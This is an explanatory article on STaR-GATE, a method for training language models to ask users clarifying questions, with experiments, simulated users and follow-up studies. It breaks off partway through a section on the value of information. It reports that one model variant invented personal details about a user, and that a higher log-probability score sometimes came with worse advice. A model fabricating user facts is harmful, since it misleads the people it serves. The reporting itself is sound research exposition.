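# STaR-GATE: training language models to ask clarifying questions about user preferences

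## Why teach a language model to ask questions?

STaR-GATE is a method for training a language model to ask its user questions before it carries out a request. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the text it has received. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models. These models usually answer a request immediately, which is often what the user wants but works badly when the request leaves out something important.

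*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a user who asks a model for a pasta recipe. A good answer for a vegetarian is a vegetarian dish, while a good answer for someone with a passion for Neapolitan cooking might be a traditional lasagna. Both people make the same request, so the model can't tell from it which recipe to write and will likely give a generic one that suits neither especially well. Asking about diet or favourite sauces would resolve much of the uncertainty.

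Researchers call this task ambiguity, meaning that the same request calls for different answers depending on who makes it. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) uses the term somewhat more broadly, for any case where more than one task fits the instructions or examples a model has received. It distinguishes this from ambiguity in the input. Someone asked whose phone it was in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" knows what the task is but lacks the information to do it. The wording of the pasta request is clear, but it doesn't settle which task the user wants done.

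Examples can sometimes supply the information that a request leaves out. Tamkin and colleagues had people and models sort sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, without telling them which of the two features counted. As the number of labelled examples grew towards twenty, the best model of the day picked up the intended rule better than the human participants did. But someone asking for help with dinner doesn't provide twenty labelled examples, so the direct way to get the missing facts from them is to ask.

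### How ratings can teach a model to guess

Models seldom ask questions partly because of how developers train them. Initial training on huge amounts of text gives a model its command of language but does not make it a useful assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means they train it further on selected examples. Some of these are good answers for the model to imitate. Others record people's judgements of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), still the dominant technique according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), paid annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train the model to produce more answers like the high-ranked ones.

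Annotators usually read a conversation up to a certain point and rank candidates for the model's next message. Suppose the candidates for the pasta request are a full recipe for carbonara and the question "Do you eat meat?". Annotators can check the recipe, but the question's value lies in the better recipe that would come two messages later, which they never see. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads annotators to favour complete but presumptuous answers. Their example is a query about football, to which both GPT-4 and Google's Gemini replied by assuming one meaning of the word. Majority voting among annotators can add to the effect, because a guess that suits most of them wins and the minority's reading of the request is ignored.

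Zhang and colleagues call this explanation speculation, but their experiment gives it some support. They ranked candidate messages by what happened after a simulated user replied. Fine-tuning on these rankings instead of ordinary ones raised F1, a measure of how well the model's answers matched those that different users expected, by 4 to 5% for each of three models. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) make the general point that each message in a conversation can earn a high reward without the conversation getting the user to their goal.

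Andukuri and colleagues base their case on *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). That study used 300 written conversations between people, 100 each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write the next message. They then counted how often people and the model did things that help make sure both sides understand each other, namely asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what the other person just said. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain any of these than the human ones. In the emotional support conversations, supporters asked a follow-up question in about 28% of their messages and asked for clarification in 3%, while the model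 asked a follow-up question in about 11% and never asked for clarification.

To test whether training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Mistral 7B. Training it to imitate good answers made no measurable difference. But the longer they trained it on preference rankings, the less often its questions and acknowledgements fell where a person would have put them, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three acts.

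*STaR-GATE* says that RLHF is associated with fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions or show acknowledgement, which is a little broader than the Mistral result. In that experiment, agreement with people about *when* to do these things fell steadily. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, but acknowledgements became more common. The summary better fits a second set of models, which other researchers had trained on real human feedback. In those models, the three acts became 7 to 12% less frequent on average, depending on the training method, and agreement with people dropped by about 40%.

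The cause may lie partly in the training data. In the rankings that Shaikh and colleagues used to train Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Those rankings were synthetic, so they are weaker evidence about human annotators than about the data developers were using. All of these models are now several generations old, but *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shortfall in logs of real chats.

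Shaikh and colleagues tried simply telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions, and it asked more of them, but the timing was poor. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, about 1.5 times the rate among human supporters. Requests for clarification remained rare, and their placement matched the human pattern less well than chance would have.

### The two methods behind the name

Instructions work better when the purpose of the conversation is to find out what someone wants. The GATE in STaR-GATE stands for generative active task elicitation, which *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced as an alternative to the two usual ways of telling a machine one's preferences. One is to write them in a prompt, which leaves all the work to the user, who may not notice what is missing. For example, a person who tells a news service that they like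 tennis might follow the professional circuit or might want to improve their own serve. The other way is to label examples, which limits the user to judging the items provided.

In GATE the model conducts an interview. It receives a description of the subject and the conversation up to that point, together with an instruction to write the most informative next question, short and free of jargon. The user replies in their own words. Li and colleagues express the aim as a trade-off. Let $f$ be the user's real preferences, $s$ the record of the interview and $\hat{f}(s)$ the predictions that a model makes from that record. A good interviewer then minimises, on average over users,

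$$\alpha \cdot C(s) + \beta \cdot A(f, \hat{f}(s))$$

where $C$ is the effort that the interview costs the user, $A$ is the distance between the model's predictions and the user's own choices, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fix how much each of them counts.

They tested the idea on 388 people, most of whom came from the online panel Prolific. Each participant was assigned one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some had up to five minutes to write a paragraph describing their views. Others spent the five minutes answering GPT-4, which gave each group either made-up cases to judge, yes-or-no questions or open-ended questions. Two further groups, for the articles only, labelled existing news items. Afterwards every participant judged a fixed set of test cases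 (16 articles, 28 thefts of bread or 54 email addresses), and GPT-4 estimated how likely they were to say yes to each, using only that person's paragraph or transcript. The score was the improvement in the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer, with earlier improvements counting for more.

In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report that open-ended questions worked better than participants' own prompts for articles and email addresses, and equally well for the ethics of stealing bread. Participants generally found an interview less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, or about equally demanding. Questions probably help partly because people do not know their own rules until they have to apply them to a case. One participant in the email task wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one that ended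 in .edu. GPT-4's predictions for this task were slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information, though Li and colleagues say this may be noise.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from real people, but it is limited. Each method had only 19 to 31 participants per topic, and when only the predictions at the end of the five minutes were scored, the advantage of the interviews was not always statistically significant. The 2023 version also describes an attempt to replace participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. GPT-4 imitated humans well on articles and email addresses but failed to do so on the moral question.

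GATE's formula defines what a good interviewer should minimise, but Li and colleagues did not train a model to minimise it. They prompted GPT-4 and relied on its existing abilities, so the model does not improve from one interview to the next.

STaR, the other half of the name, is a way for a model to improve through practice. It is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted models to reason step by step before they answered, at a time when collecting written reasoning from people was expensive. They had thousands of questions with known answers and only a handful of worked solutions, about ten for a typical task. Their loop runs as follows:

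1. Show the model the worked solutions, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in the set.
2. Discard every attempt that ends in a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the attempts that remain.
4. Return to the first step with the fine-tuned model, and stop when the results no longer improve.

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model, which keeps overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) from building up. By itself, this loop stalls, because questions the model always gets wrong add nothing to its training. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and added the result to the training set without the hint.

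STaR grades only the final answer, not the reasoning. In reinforcement learning terms, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer $\hat{y}$ equals the known answer $y$ and 0 otherwise, and discarding the failures gives them no weight in training. This crude signal produced a large improvement in 2022. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, scored 60.0% when Zelikman and colleagues trained it to answer directly and 72.5% when they trained it with STaR. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about thirty times as large, scored 73.0%. Some bad reasoning still earns a reward, because a model guessing at random among five options is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions make this problem worse.

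GATE's interviews can't be run through STaR's loop unchanged, because the loop's second step needs an answer key. A question like "Do you eat meat?" is neither right nor wrong, and the carbonara recipe that might follow is right for one person and useless to another. A program that collected ten conversations about pasta would have no way to choose which to keep. Andukuri and colleagues also saw drawbacks in other researchers' methods for improving a model's questions. One method limited the model to asking for comparisons between pairs of options with a fixed list of features. Another needed a set of good dialogues from an expert model beforehand and did not focus on preferences.

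Chinmaya Andukuri, Jan-Philipp Fränken, Tobias Gerstenberg and Noah Goodman, all of Stanford University, released STaR-GATE in March 2024 and presented it at that year's Conference on Language Modeling. Goodman also co-wrote the papers on task ambiguity, GATE and STaR. STaR-GATE replaces the answer key with an invented user who has a written description. A second model reads the description and writes the answer that user ought to get. A conversation is considered better the easier it makes that answer to predict.

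## How does STaR-GATE train a model to ask?

STaR-GATE uses three language models but trains only one, the Questioner. The Questioner receives a request and the user's name, asks questions, and then answers the request. The Roleplayer plays the user. It receives the request and a persona (a short written description of an invented person) and replies to the questions as that person would. The Oracle also receives the persona but takes no part in the conversation. It writes the gold response, a personalised answer that the method uses as its target.

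Andukuri and colleagues chose Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weights model, as the Questioner. The Roleplayer was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a larger open model from the same company. The Oracle was GPT-4, the most capable model available when they built their dataset.

The requests came from an open collection of messages that people had written to an assistant. Andukuri and colleagues took 550 of them, including "Can you recommend me a good book to read" and "How do I get ahold of my Congressman". GPT-4 then invented 110 personas, working each time from two examples. Within each part of the dataset, every request went with every persona:

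| Part of the dataset | Requests | Personas | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training split | 250 | 50 | 12,500 |
| Second training split | 250 | 50 | 12,500 |
| Test set | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 110 | 25,500 |

One of the personas is Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. She grew up on the Croatian coast, learned to sail from her father and exchanges mysterious letters with someone whose message she found in a bottle. One request paired with her is "What must I do to prepare for a job interview?"

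GPT-4 had instructions to use a person's background where it helped and omit it where it was irrelevant. Its gold response for Zara advises her to review her latest research and, since she lives somewhere remote, to check her internet connection. It also compares unexpected interview questions to her mysterious letters and recommends a routine as calming as sailing. A conversation that brings up sailing therefore makes this answer easier to predict, although sailing has little to do with job interviews. The quality of the Oracle's personalized answers limits the quality of the training.

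### How a conversation gets its score

The score of a conversation is the log-probability of the gold response after that conversation. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, based on everything before it. The log-probability of the whole text is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The model only calculates how likely it would have been to write the gold response, and doesn't have to write it.

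Let $t_i$ be a request, $u_j$ a persona, $g_{ij}$ the gold response for that pair and $s_{ij}$ a conversation between the Questioner and the Roleplayer. Andukuri and colleagues want a Questioner that maximises

$$J = \sum_i \sum_j \mathbb{E}_{s_{ij}} \left[ \log p_{\text{initial}}(g_{ij} \mid t_i, s_{ij}) \right]$$

where $p_{\text{initial}}$ is the probability according to the initial model, which is Mistral 7B Instruct before any STaR-GATE training. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the conversations that the Questioner and Roleplayer might have. The persona $u_j$ doesn't appear among the things the scoring model knows, so facts about the user can only raise the score if they come out in the conversation.

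The initial model scores the conversations in every round, even after the Questioner has changed. If the Questioner scored its own conversations, its scores could rise just because it had adapted to GPT-4's writing style.

In an example with invented numbers, a vegetarian with two children asks for a pasta recipe, and the gold response is a 150-token recipe for spinach lasagna.

| Conversation | Log-probability of the gold response (invented) |
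|---|---|
| None | −230 |
| The model asks about favourite films, and the user names one | −229 |
| The model asks whether the user eats meat, and the user says no | −215 |
| The model asks whether the user eats meat, and the user says no and adds that the children love lasagna | −200 |

The last conversation has the highest score, 15 higher than the one above it. That difference makes the whole recipe about 3.3 million times as probable ($e^{15}$), but over 150 tokens, each token is only about 10% more probable on average.

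### One round of training

Each round turns these scores into training examples:

1. The current Questioner and the Roleplayer hold ten conversations for every pair in one of the training splits. Each conversation has between one and three questions.
2. The initial model scores the ten conversations, and the program keeps the best one.
3. The current Questioner reads the best conversation and writes an answer to the request.
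4. The program fine-tunes the initial model on the questions from the best conversations and on the answers that followed. The result is the Questioner for the next round.

Each round produces 125,000 conversations from the 12,500 pairs in a split, and the program discards nine tenths of them. Andukuri and colleagues ran three rounds, alternating between the two splits so that the Questioner never produced training data about requests or people it had just trained on. As in STaR, every round of fine-tuning restarts from the initial model.

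During fine-tuning, STaR-GATE excludes the user's replies from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The replies remain in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so it learns to ask and to answer without also learning to talk like the user.

Unlike STaR, which could discard every failed attempt, STaR-GATE has no wrong answers to filter out, so it keeps the best of ten conversations from every pair. The best of ten poor conversations therefore enters the training set on the same terms as the best of ten good ones.

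The best conversation may also rank first because of what the user volunteers. In the pasta example, the last two conversations contain the same question, and the last one wins only because the user happened to mention lasagna. The Roleplayer must keep its replies short and may not answer its own request, but its instructions don't restrict it to what the Questioner asked. In one conversation that Andukuri and colleagues reproduce, the Questioner asks Zara about her work experience, the industries that interest her and her free time. In her reply she mentions, without being asked, that she is currently in the Andes, and the gold response happens to contain advice for someone in a remote place.

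Some of this is luck, and should largely average out over 12,500 pairs. A Roleplayer that is always forthcoming is a bigger problem, because a vague question then does about as well as a precise one, and training does little to teach the Questioner the difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about its own training method, which also rewards a model when a reply makes a hidden target more probable. Its simulated user therefore reveals information only when the question is specific and relevant. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) similarly told their simulated user never to volunteer details.

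Another drawback of scoring whole conversations is that the model learns to imitate every question in a winning conversation, including pointless ones. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) criticises STaR-GATE for this and proposes CIGAsk, which scores each question separately. A fixed model computes the log-probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply to a question, and the difference is that question's reward. In the pasta example, this would show that the question about films, which gained only one point, was of little use. But the question about meat would still score higher when the user was talkative, because the extra information is part of the reply.

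### Why the model also practises answering

The objective $J$ rewards questions and nothing else. A model that trained only on questions might forget how to answer, which would make it useless as an assistant. Andukuri and colleagues therefore add a term that penalises the new Questioner if its answers move too far from those of the previous one:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{previous}}(r \mid t_i, s_{ij}) \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}(r \mid t_i, s_{ij})\right)$$

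Here $r$ is an answer to the request, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of $\log p_{\text{previous}}(r) - \log p_{\text{new}}(r)$ over answers that the previous model would give. Training can't change the first term, so it can reduce the divergence only by making those answers more probable under the new model. Fine-tuning on them does this, which is why the current Questioner writes an answer in the third step of each round. The program uses one answer per conversation, generated by picking the most probable token each time, so this only approximates the formula.

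This step uses the score to choose which conversations to keep, but it adds the answer that follows each one to the training set whatever its quality. The model still gets practice in using what the user has told it, because these answers follow informative conversations.

Andukuri and colleagues checked the design by training two altered versions. In one, they fine-tuned the model on questions alone, without the answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated this model's answers worse with each round, and Zara's case shows why. After she had replied to questions about her background, the model should have given her advice on her interview. Instead, it asked how she planned to highlight her research experience, which projects she would like to discuss and how she would work sailing into the conversation.

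The other version fine-tuned the model on the gold responses instead of its own answers. The resulting model told Zara, who is not a writer and has no python, to prepare a good résumé "since you're a writer" and to practise her answers with her pet python, Nimbus. GPT-4 wrote the gold responses and was a much stronger writer than Mistral 7B, yet it judged the model trained on them to be worse than the initial model at first and only level with it later.

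According to Andukuri and colleagues, this happens because the Oracle had read the whole persona, while the Questioner knew only what had come up in the conversation. The gold responses are full of personal details that the user never mentioned. A model that imitates them learns that a good answer contains such details, and makes them up when it doesn't have any. STaR's hints also gave a model information that it would not have later, but they helped because a model can often work out the answer to a common-sense question by reasoning. It can't work out personal details, such as whether someone owns a snake, by reasoning about job interviews.

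This version also gave the gold responses a slightly higher log-probability than standard STaR-GATE did. So a model can do better on the quantity the method is designed to maximise and still give worse advice.

### What the setup decides in advance

STaR-GATE teaches a model what to ask, but not how to decide whether to ask. The prompt for the questioning stage tells the model to produce an open-ended question every time and never to answer the request directly. It also threatens that if the model doesn't comply, it will have to pay 2,000 dollars, lose its job and have its kitten kidnapped. Threats like these were a common way to get models of that period to follow instructions. A user who asks which wine goes best with steak will therefore get a question first, even if the same answer would suit almost anyone.

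The program, rather than the model, sets the number of questions. It picks one, two or three at random, with about equal probability, so that the model does not get used to conversations of a single length. After the last question, the program repeats the original request to prompt the final answer. The Questioner of Pranav M R and colleagues, by contrast, decides after each reply whether to ask another question.

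Unlike GATE's formula, the objective $J$ also has no term for the user's effort, so a long question that covers many subjects can only help, as long as the user answers it. The prompt specifies "bite-sized" questions of at most three sentences, but the trained model's message to Zara covers her professional background, the industry, her strengths, her weaknesses and what attracts her to the organisation. The initial model asked her about the industry, the role and the company culture. One pair of examples doesn't establish a trend, but the objective does favor broader questions.

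### Learning from the worst conversation as well

Of the ten conversations about each pair, STaR-GATE learns from one and ignores the other nine. Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, argue that this never teaches the model what to avoid, so irrelevant questions survive. Their method keeps the roles, the scoring and the size of the dataset, but picks out the worst of the ten conversations along with the best. It first fine-tunes the model on the best ones, much as STaR-GATE does. It then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique for training on pairs of better and worse examples. For the best questions $q_w$ and the worst questions $q_l$, the loss is

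$$L_c = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(q_w \mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_w \mid t)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(q_l \mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_l \mid t)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of it from just before this step, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to the difference. The loss falls when the model makes the best questions more probable, relative to the worst, than the copy did. A second loss of the same form compares the answers that followed the two conversations.

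This uses more of the data, but it also lets the user's mood affect training more. If the user replies tersely to a sensible question, that conversation can rank as the worst, and the model then learns to avoid the question.

With Mistral 7B as the Questioner, GPT-4 preferred TO-GATE's answers to the initial model's in 83.15% of comparisons, compared with 73.83% for Dou and Liu's own run of STaR-GATE. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. The order affected the results, with STaR-GATE's answers winning 82% of the time when they came first and about 66% when they came second.

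In the published version of the paper, Dou and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 7B as the Questioner. TO-GATE won again, by 81.50% to 77.76%, but its lead shrank to less than four points. They also tried DPO without the initial fine-tuning on good conversations, which did much worse than STaR-GATE with both models (61.33% with Mistral and 56.57% with Gemma). Bad examples seem to help only once the model has learned from good ones. Even with TO-GATE, better questions did not reliably produce better answers. After the second round of training with Mistral, the log-probability of the gold responses kept rising for another round, but the quality of the answers no longer kept pace.

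## Did the training work, and would it work with real people?

After two rounds of STaR-GATE training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's in 72% of comparisons. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from better questions, and the test involved no real people.

### Two measures of success

Andukuri and colleagues tested the Questioner after each round on the 50 requests and 10 personas that they had kept out of training. One measure was the log-probability of the gold response, which is the quantity that the training maximises. The Questioner held ten conversations about each of the 500 pairs, and the initial model computed how probable the gold response was under four conditions:

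| What the initial model sees besides the request | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows how well it does without knowing the user |
| The full persona | Shows roughly what a perfect interview could achieve |
| A conversation with the right user | Tests the Questioner |
| A conversation with a different test user | Separates facts about this user from anything else a conversation adds |

The log-probability rose over the rounds of training with both the right and the wrong user, though it stayed much lower with the wrong one. Andukuri and colleagues attribute the rise with the wrong user to overlap between the personas. June owns a small bistro and loves music, while Reece likes vintage jazz and is learning to cook, so what June says about food can help to predict an answer for Reece. Another possible cause is that gold responses are highly personal, and a conversation about anyone's hobbies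 may make such answers more likely. In either case, only the gap between the right and the wrong user reflects what the model found out about the individual.

A higher log-probability doesn't guarantee better advice, as the version trained on gold responses showed. The other measure compared the answers themselves. The trained model and the initial model each questioned the Roleplayer and then answered the request. GPT-4 read the persona, the request and the two answers (in random order), then wrote a short comparison and picked a winner. Most of the improvement came in the first round of training, and the trained model's win rate peaked at 72% after the second.

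Each win rate is based on about 300 comparisons. For a share of 72%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{300}} \approx 0.026$$

which gives a 95% margin of about five points either way, or 67 to 77%. This treats the comparisons as independent, although they involve only ten invented people. If results for the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the margin would grow to about eight points. Even then, the win rate would be far above the 50% that chance would produce. Dou and Liu's own run of STaR-GATE also gave a similar figure.

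Since the initial model asked questions too, the 72% measures the benefit of the training, not what a user gains by answering questions instead of getting an answer straight away. Having the initial model also answer the request without asking questions would have provided that comparison with little extra work.

### Better questions or better use of the replies?

STaR-GATE trains a model to ask questions and then answer the request, so either skill could explain the result. To separate the two, Andukuri and colleagues had the initial model write two answers, one based on the trained model's conversation with the user and one based on the initial model's own conversation with the user.

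| Who asks the questions | Who answers the request | Win rate against the initial model doing both |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Trained model | 72% after two rounds |
| Trained model | Initial model | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |
| Initial model | Trained model | Not tested |

With about 300 comparisons, the margin of error is nearly six points, so 57% is only just distinguishable from chance. After three rounds there was no advantage. Andukuri and colleagues explain that the initial model hadn't been trained to write answers based on this kind of conversation, so it never learned to use one. If they are right, the questions did improve, but they only help a model that has been trained to use the replies.

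The same numbers would also fit if much of the gain came from using the replies and the questions mattered little. The published conversations with Zara about her job interview offer some support for both explanations. Zara told the initial model that she would be leading a team and was excited about the institution's telescopes. It mentioned neither in its answer and advised her to dress professionally and bring copies of her résumé. A model that was better at using replies could have done more with the same conversation. The trained model's first piece of advice, on the other hand, depended on a question it had asked about her weaknesses. She said that she struggles to explain her work in simple terms, and the model suggested that she practise doing so with a friend.

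The scorer stayed the same, so the log-probabilities rose because the conversations changed. The third-round conversations made GPT-4's answer easier to predict, but the initial model wrote no better answers from them than from its own conversations.

Having the trained model answer from the initial model's conversations would largely settle whether its questions improved. If it still won about 72% of the time, the new questions would have contributed very little, whereas a drop to around 50% would mean that its skill at answering depended on asking the right questions. Without this comparison, the 72% win rate is good evidence that asking and answering improved as a whole, but much weaker evidence that the model learned to ask better questions.

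### Changing the other models

The Questioner practised with only one Roleplayer, Mixtral 8x7B, so it might have learned what works on Mixtral in particular. To test this, Andukuri and colleagues had other models play the user. The win rate was 65% with Mistral 7B after two rounds and peaked at 62% with Gemma 7B after one, so most of the advantage remained. The seven-point drop with Mistral could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is nearly four points, but the larger drop with Gemma is less likely to be. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may be worse at playing a person, and recommend training with several Roleplayers. However, all the Roleplayers had the same instructions, so the test varied the model far more than the kind of user it was playing.

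A further experiment did not use GPT-4 to score the training conversations. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, served as Questioner, Roleplayer and Oracle, and reached a win rate of 65% after one round, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the Oracle. This suggests that the method doesn't need a much stronger model to write its targets. However, Andukuri and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and with samples of this size the true difference could be several points.

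The experiment also bears on a weakness of the main result, for which GPT-4 wrote both the personas and the gold responses and then judged the answers. Training could have taught the Questioner to personalise in the way GPT-4 does, which GPT-4 would rate highly whether or not it helped anyone else. The judging instructions increase this risk because GPT-4 had to pick the answer "more aligned with the user's background and preferences", which isn't necessarily the more accurate or useful one. An answer could win because it mentions Zara's research, even if its advice would suit any applicant.

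There is some evidence that GPT-4 didn't simply reward its own style. It initially rated the version trained on its gold responses below the untrained model, and with Llama as the Oracle, a model won without learning from GPT-4's targets. But Andukuri and colleagues report no human ratings to compare with GPT-4's choices, so we don't know how often people would have agreed with those choices.

### How simulated users differ from people

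The Roleplayer is unusually cooperative. It answers every question and never abandons the conversation. According to its instructions, its replies will help the assistant construct a perfect answer and should be fewer than three sentences long, but in the published conversations they are usually longer. A real person who wanted a pasta recipe might reply "not really" or look for one elsewhere.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences in customer service. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models playing customers dealt with the same AI agent on 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers also tended to give their details up front and complain less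 when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

A language model was also an unreliable substitute for people in rating the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than the people who had dealt with it did, and overestimated how willing customers would be to use it again. Such leniency matters less for STaR-GATE, where GPT-4 chose between two answers and would have been lenient towards both. But the ratings do show that reading a conversation is a poor guide to how the user experienced it, and the STaR-GATE test doesn't measure users' irritation at being questioned.

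These differences would matter less if a model trained with simulated users still served people better. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning and varied only the simulated user. One was a language model instructed to play a person with a given goal, which is the usual approach. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the human side of about 269,000 real conversations with chatbots. In both cases, two other language models scored the training conversations for helpfulness.

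The researchers then recruited 283 people, who each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better reply.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the simulator fitted to human messages, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
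| Trained with the simulator fitted to human messages, against the one trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

So training with a role-playing model produced no detectable benefit for people. In simulation, the assistant's average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the simulated user it had trained with, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 with the simulator fitted to human messages. STaR-GATE's win rate also fell when the Roleplayer changed, though by less. Testing with other role-playing models can't show how much further it would fall with people.

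Making the role-player more realistic helped somewhat. Suh and colleagues tested this on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, using language models to check the answers. Against the untrained assistant, the win rate was 55.4% after training with the basic role-player, 59.9% when each training conversation opened with a real person's message, and 61.3% when the role-player also had a persona. Most of this gain came from the real opening messages. The assistant trained with personas as well had a win rate of only 51.0% (±2.8 points) against the one trained with real opening messages alone. Training with the simulator fitted to human messages worked better still, with a win rate of 68.4% against the untrained assistant. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant gain, so replacing Mixtral with a stronger model might not make STaR-GATE's simulated users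 more useful for training.

These results are a reason not to assume that STaR-GATE would work with people, but they don't show that it would fail. Suh and colleagues trained general assistants on ratings of helpfulness, whereas STaR-GATE trains a model to uncover facts about a user. The role-player behind the 50.6% result had no varied personas and wrote its own opening message, while STaR-GATE starts from requests that people wrote. The WildBench test did use personas, but they described habits such as impatience or careless typing and included no life story or tastes for an assistant to discover.

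Another study suggests that skill at asking questions can carry over from simulated users to real people. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model with simulated users to ask about details missing from a request for an image, then tested it in 456 sessions with 76 people. Participants wrote their own requests and decided when to stop answering. With the trained model, they got images significantly closer to the reference picture they were trying to match, while answering fewer questions and spending less time. This study is closer to STaR-GATE's purpose than the writing study, because the model's reward depended on recovering hidden information. But participants could look at the picture to answer a question about, say, the color of a car, whereas someone asking for career advice may not know which facts about themselves matter, or may not have made up their mind.

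### Can training get closer to real users?

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an obvious remedy, training with less helpful simulated users, on agents that handle shop orders and travel bookings. Sentences in the user's replies were replaced at random with the word "inaudible". On the shop tasks, an agent trained with complete replies succeeded 53.9% of the time when replies were complete and 41.2% when each sentence had a 40% chance of being replaced. Agents trained with missing sentences did no better with these incomplete replies, succeeding 40.2% and 39.2% of the time. On the booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask questions roughly five times as often after a gap, but had almost no effect on success.

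Giving credit to individual turns helped. Bao and colleagues had the agent keep notes on what the task required, what was still missing and how it was trying to fill the gap. Their program compared turns from different attempts in which the notes described the same situation, and rewarded those that led to better outcomes. For the smaller of their two models, this raised the success rate on the booking tasks with incomplete replies from 72.0% to 76.8%. If the same holds for STaR-GATE, making the Roleplayer more reticent might achieve little as long as the program accepts or rejects whole conversations. The comparison is loose, however, because a reticent person doesn't mark where information is missing, and all the users in this experiment were simulated.

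Developers can also train models on real conversations instead of simulated users. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 2,000 conversations between pharmacists and patients. At each point in a conversation, a language model used the rest of the conversation to identify what information the pharmacist went on to obtain. The model in training earned a full reward for a question aimed precisely at that information and half for one that was only relevant, but only if it was also right about whether to continue or stop. For a model with seven billion parameters, the share of precisely aimed questions rose from 13% to 41%, and the model recognised when to stop 93% of the time, up from 16%. In STaR-GATE, the program decides when to stop.

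Alibaba then used a larger model, trained in the same way on far more data, in an online service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. Wei and colleagues report that in a four-week live test, its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as past conversations at a similar service staffed by people. These are the company's own figures, the two services may have had different customers, and a purchase doesn't show that the customer got the right medicine.

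Logs record how real patients behave, but learning from them requires examples of someone asking good questions. Pharmacists produce such examples through their work. Ordinary chatbot logs contain far fewer because the models seldom ask questions.

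## When is a question worth asking, and can STaR-GATE tell?

A question takes up the user's time, and it helps only if the reply could change what the assistant does next. In decision theory, the value of information is how much learning the answer is expected to improve the final decision. An assistant should ask when that improvement is worth the user's time.

Suppose that 30% of the people who request a pasta recipe are vegetarians, and that the two possible recipes are worth the following amounts to them:

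| | To a vegetarian (probability 0.3) | To a meat-eater (probability 0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat recipe | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Vegetarian recipe | 1 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

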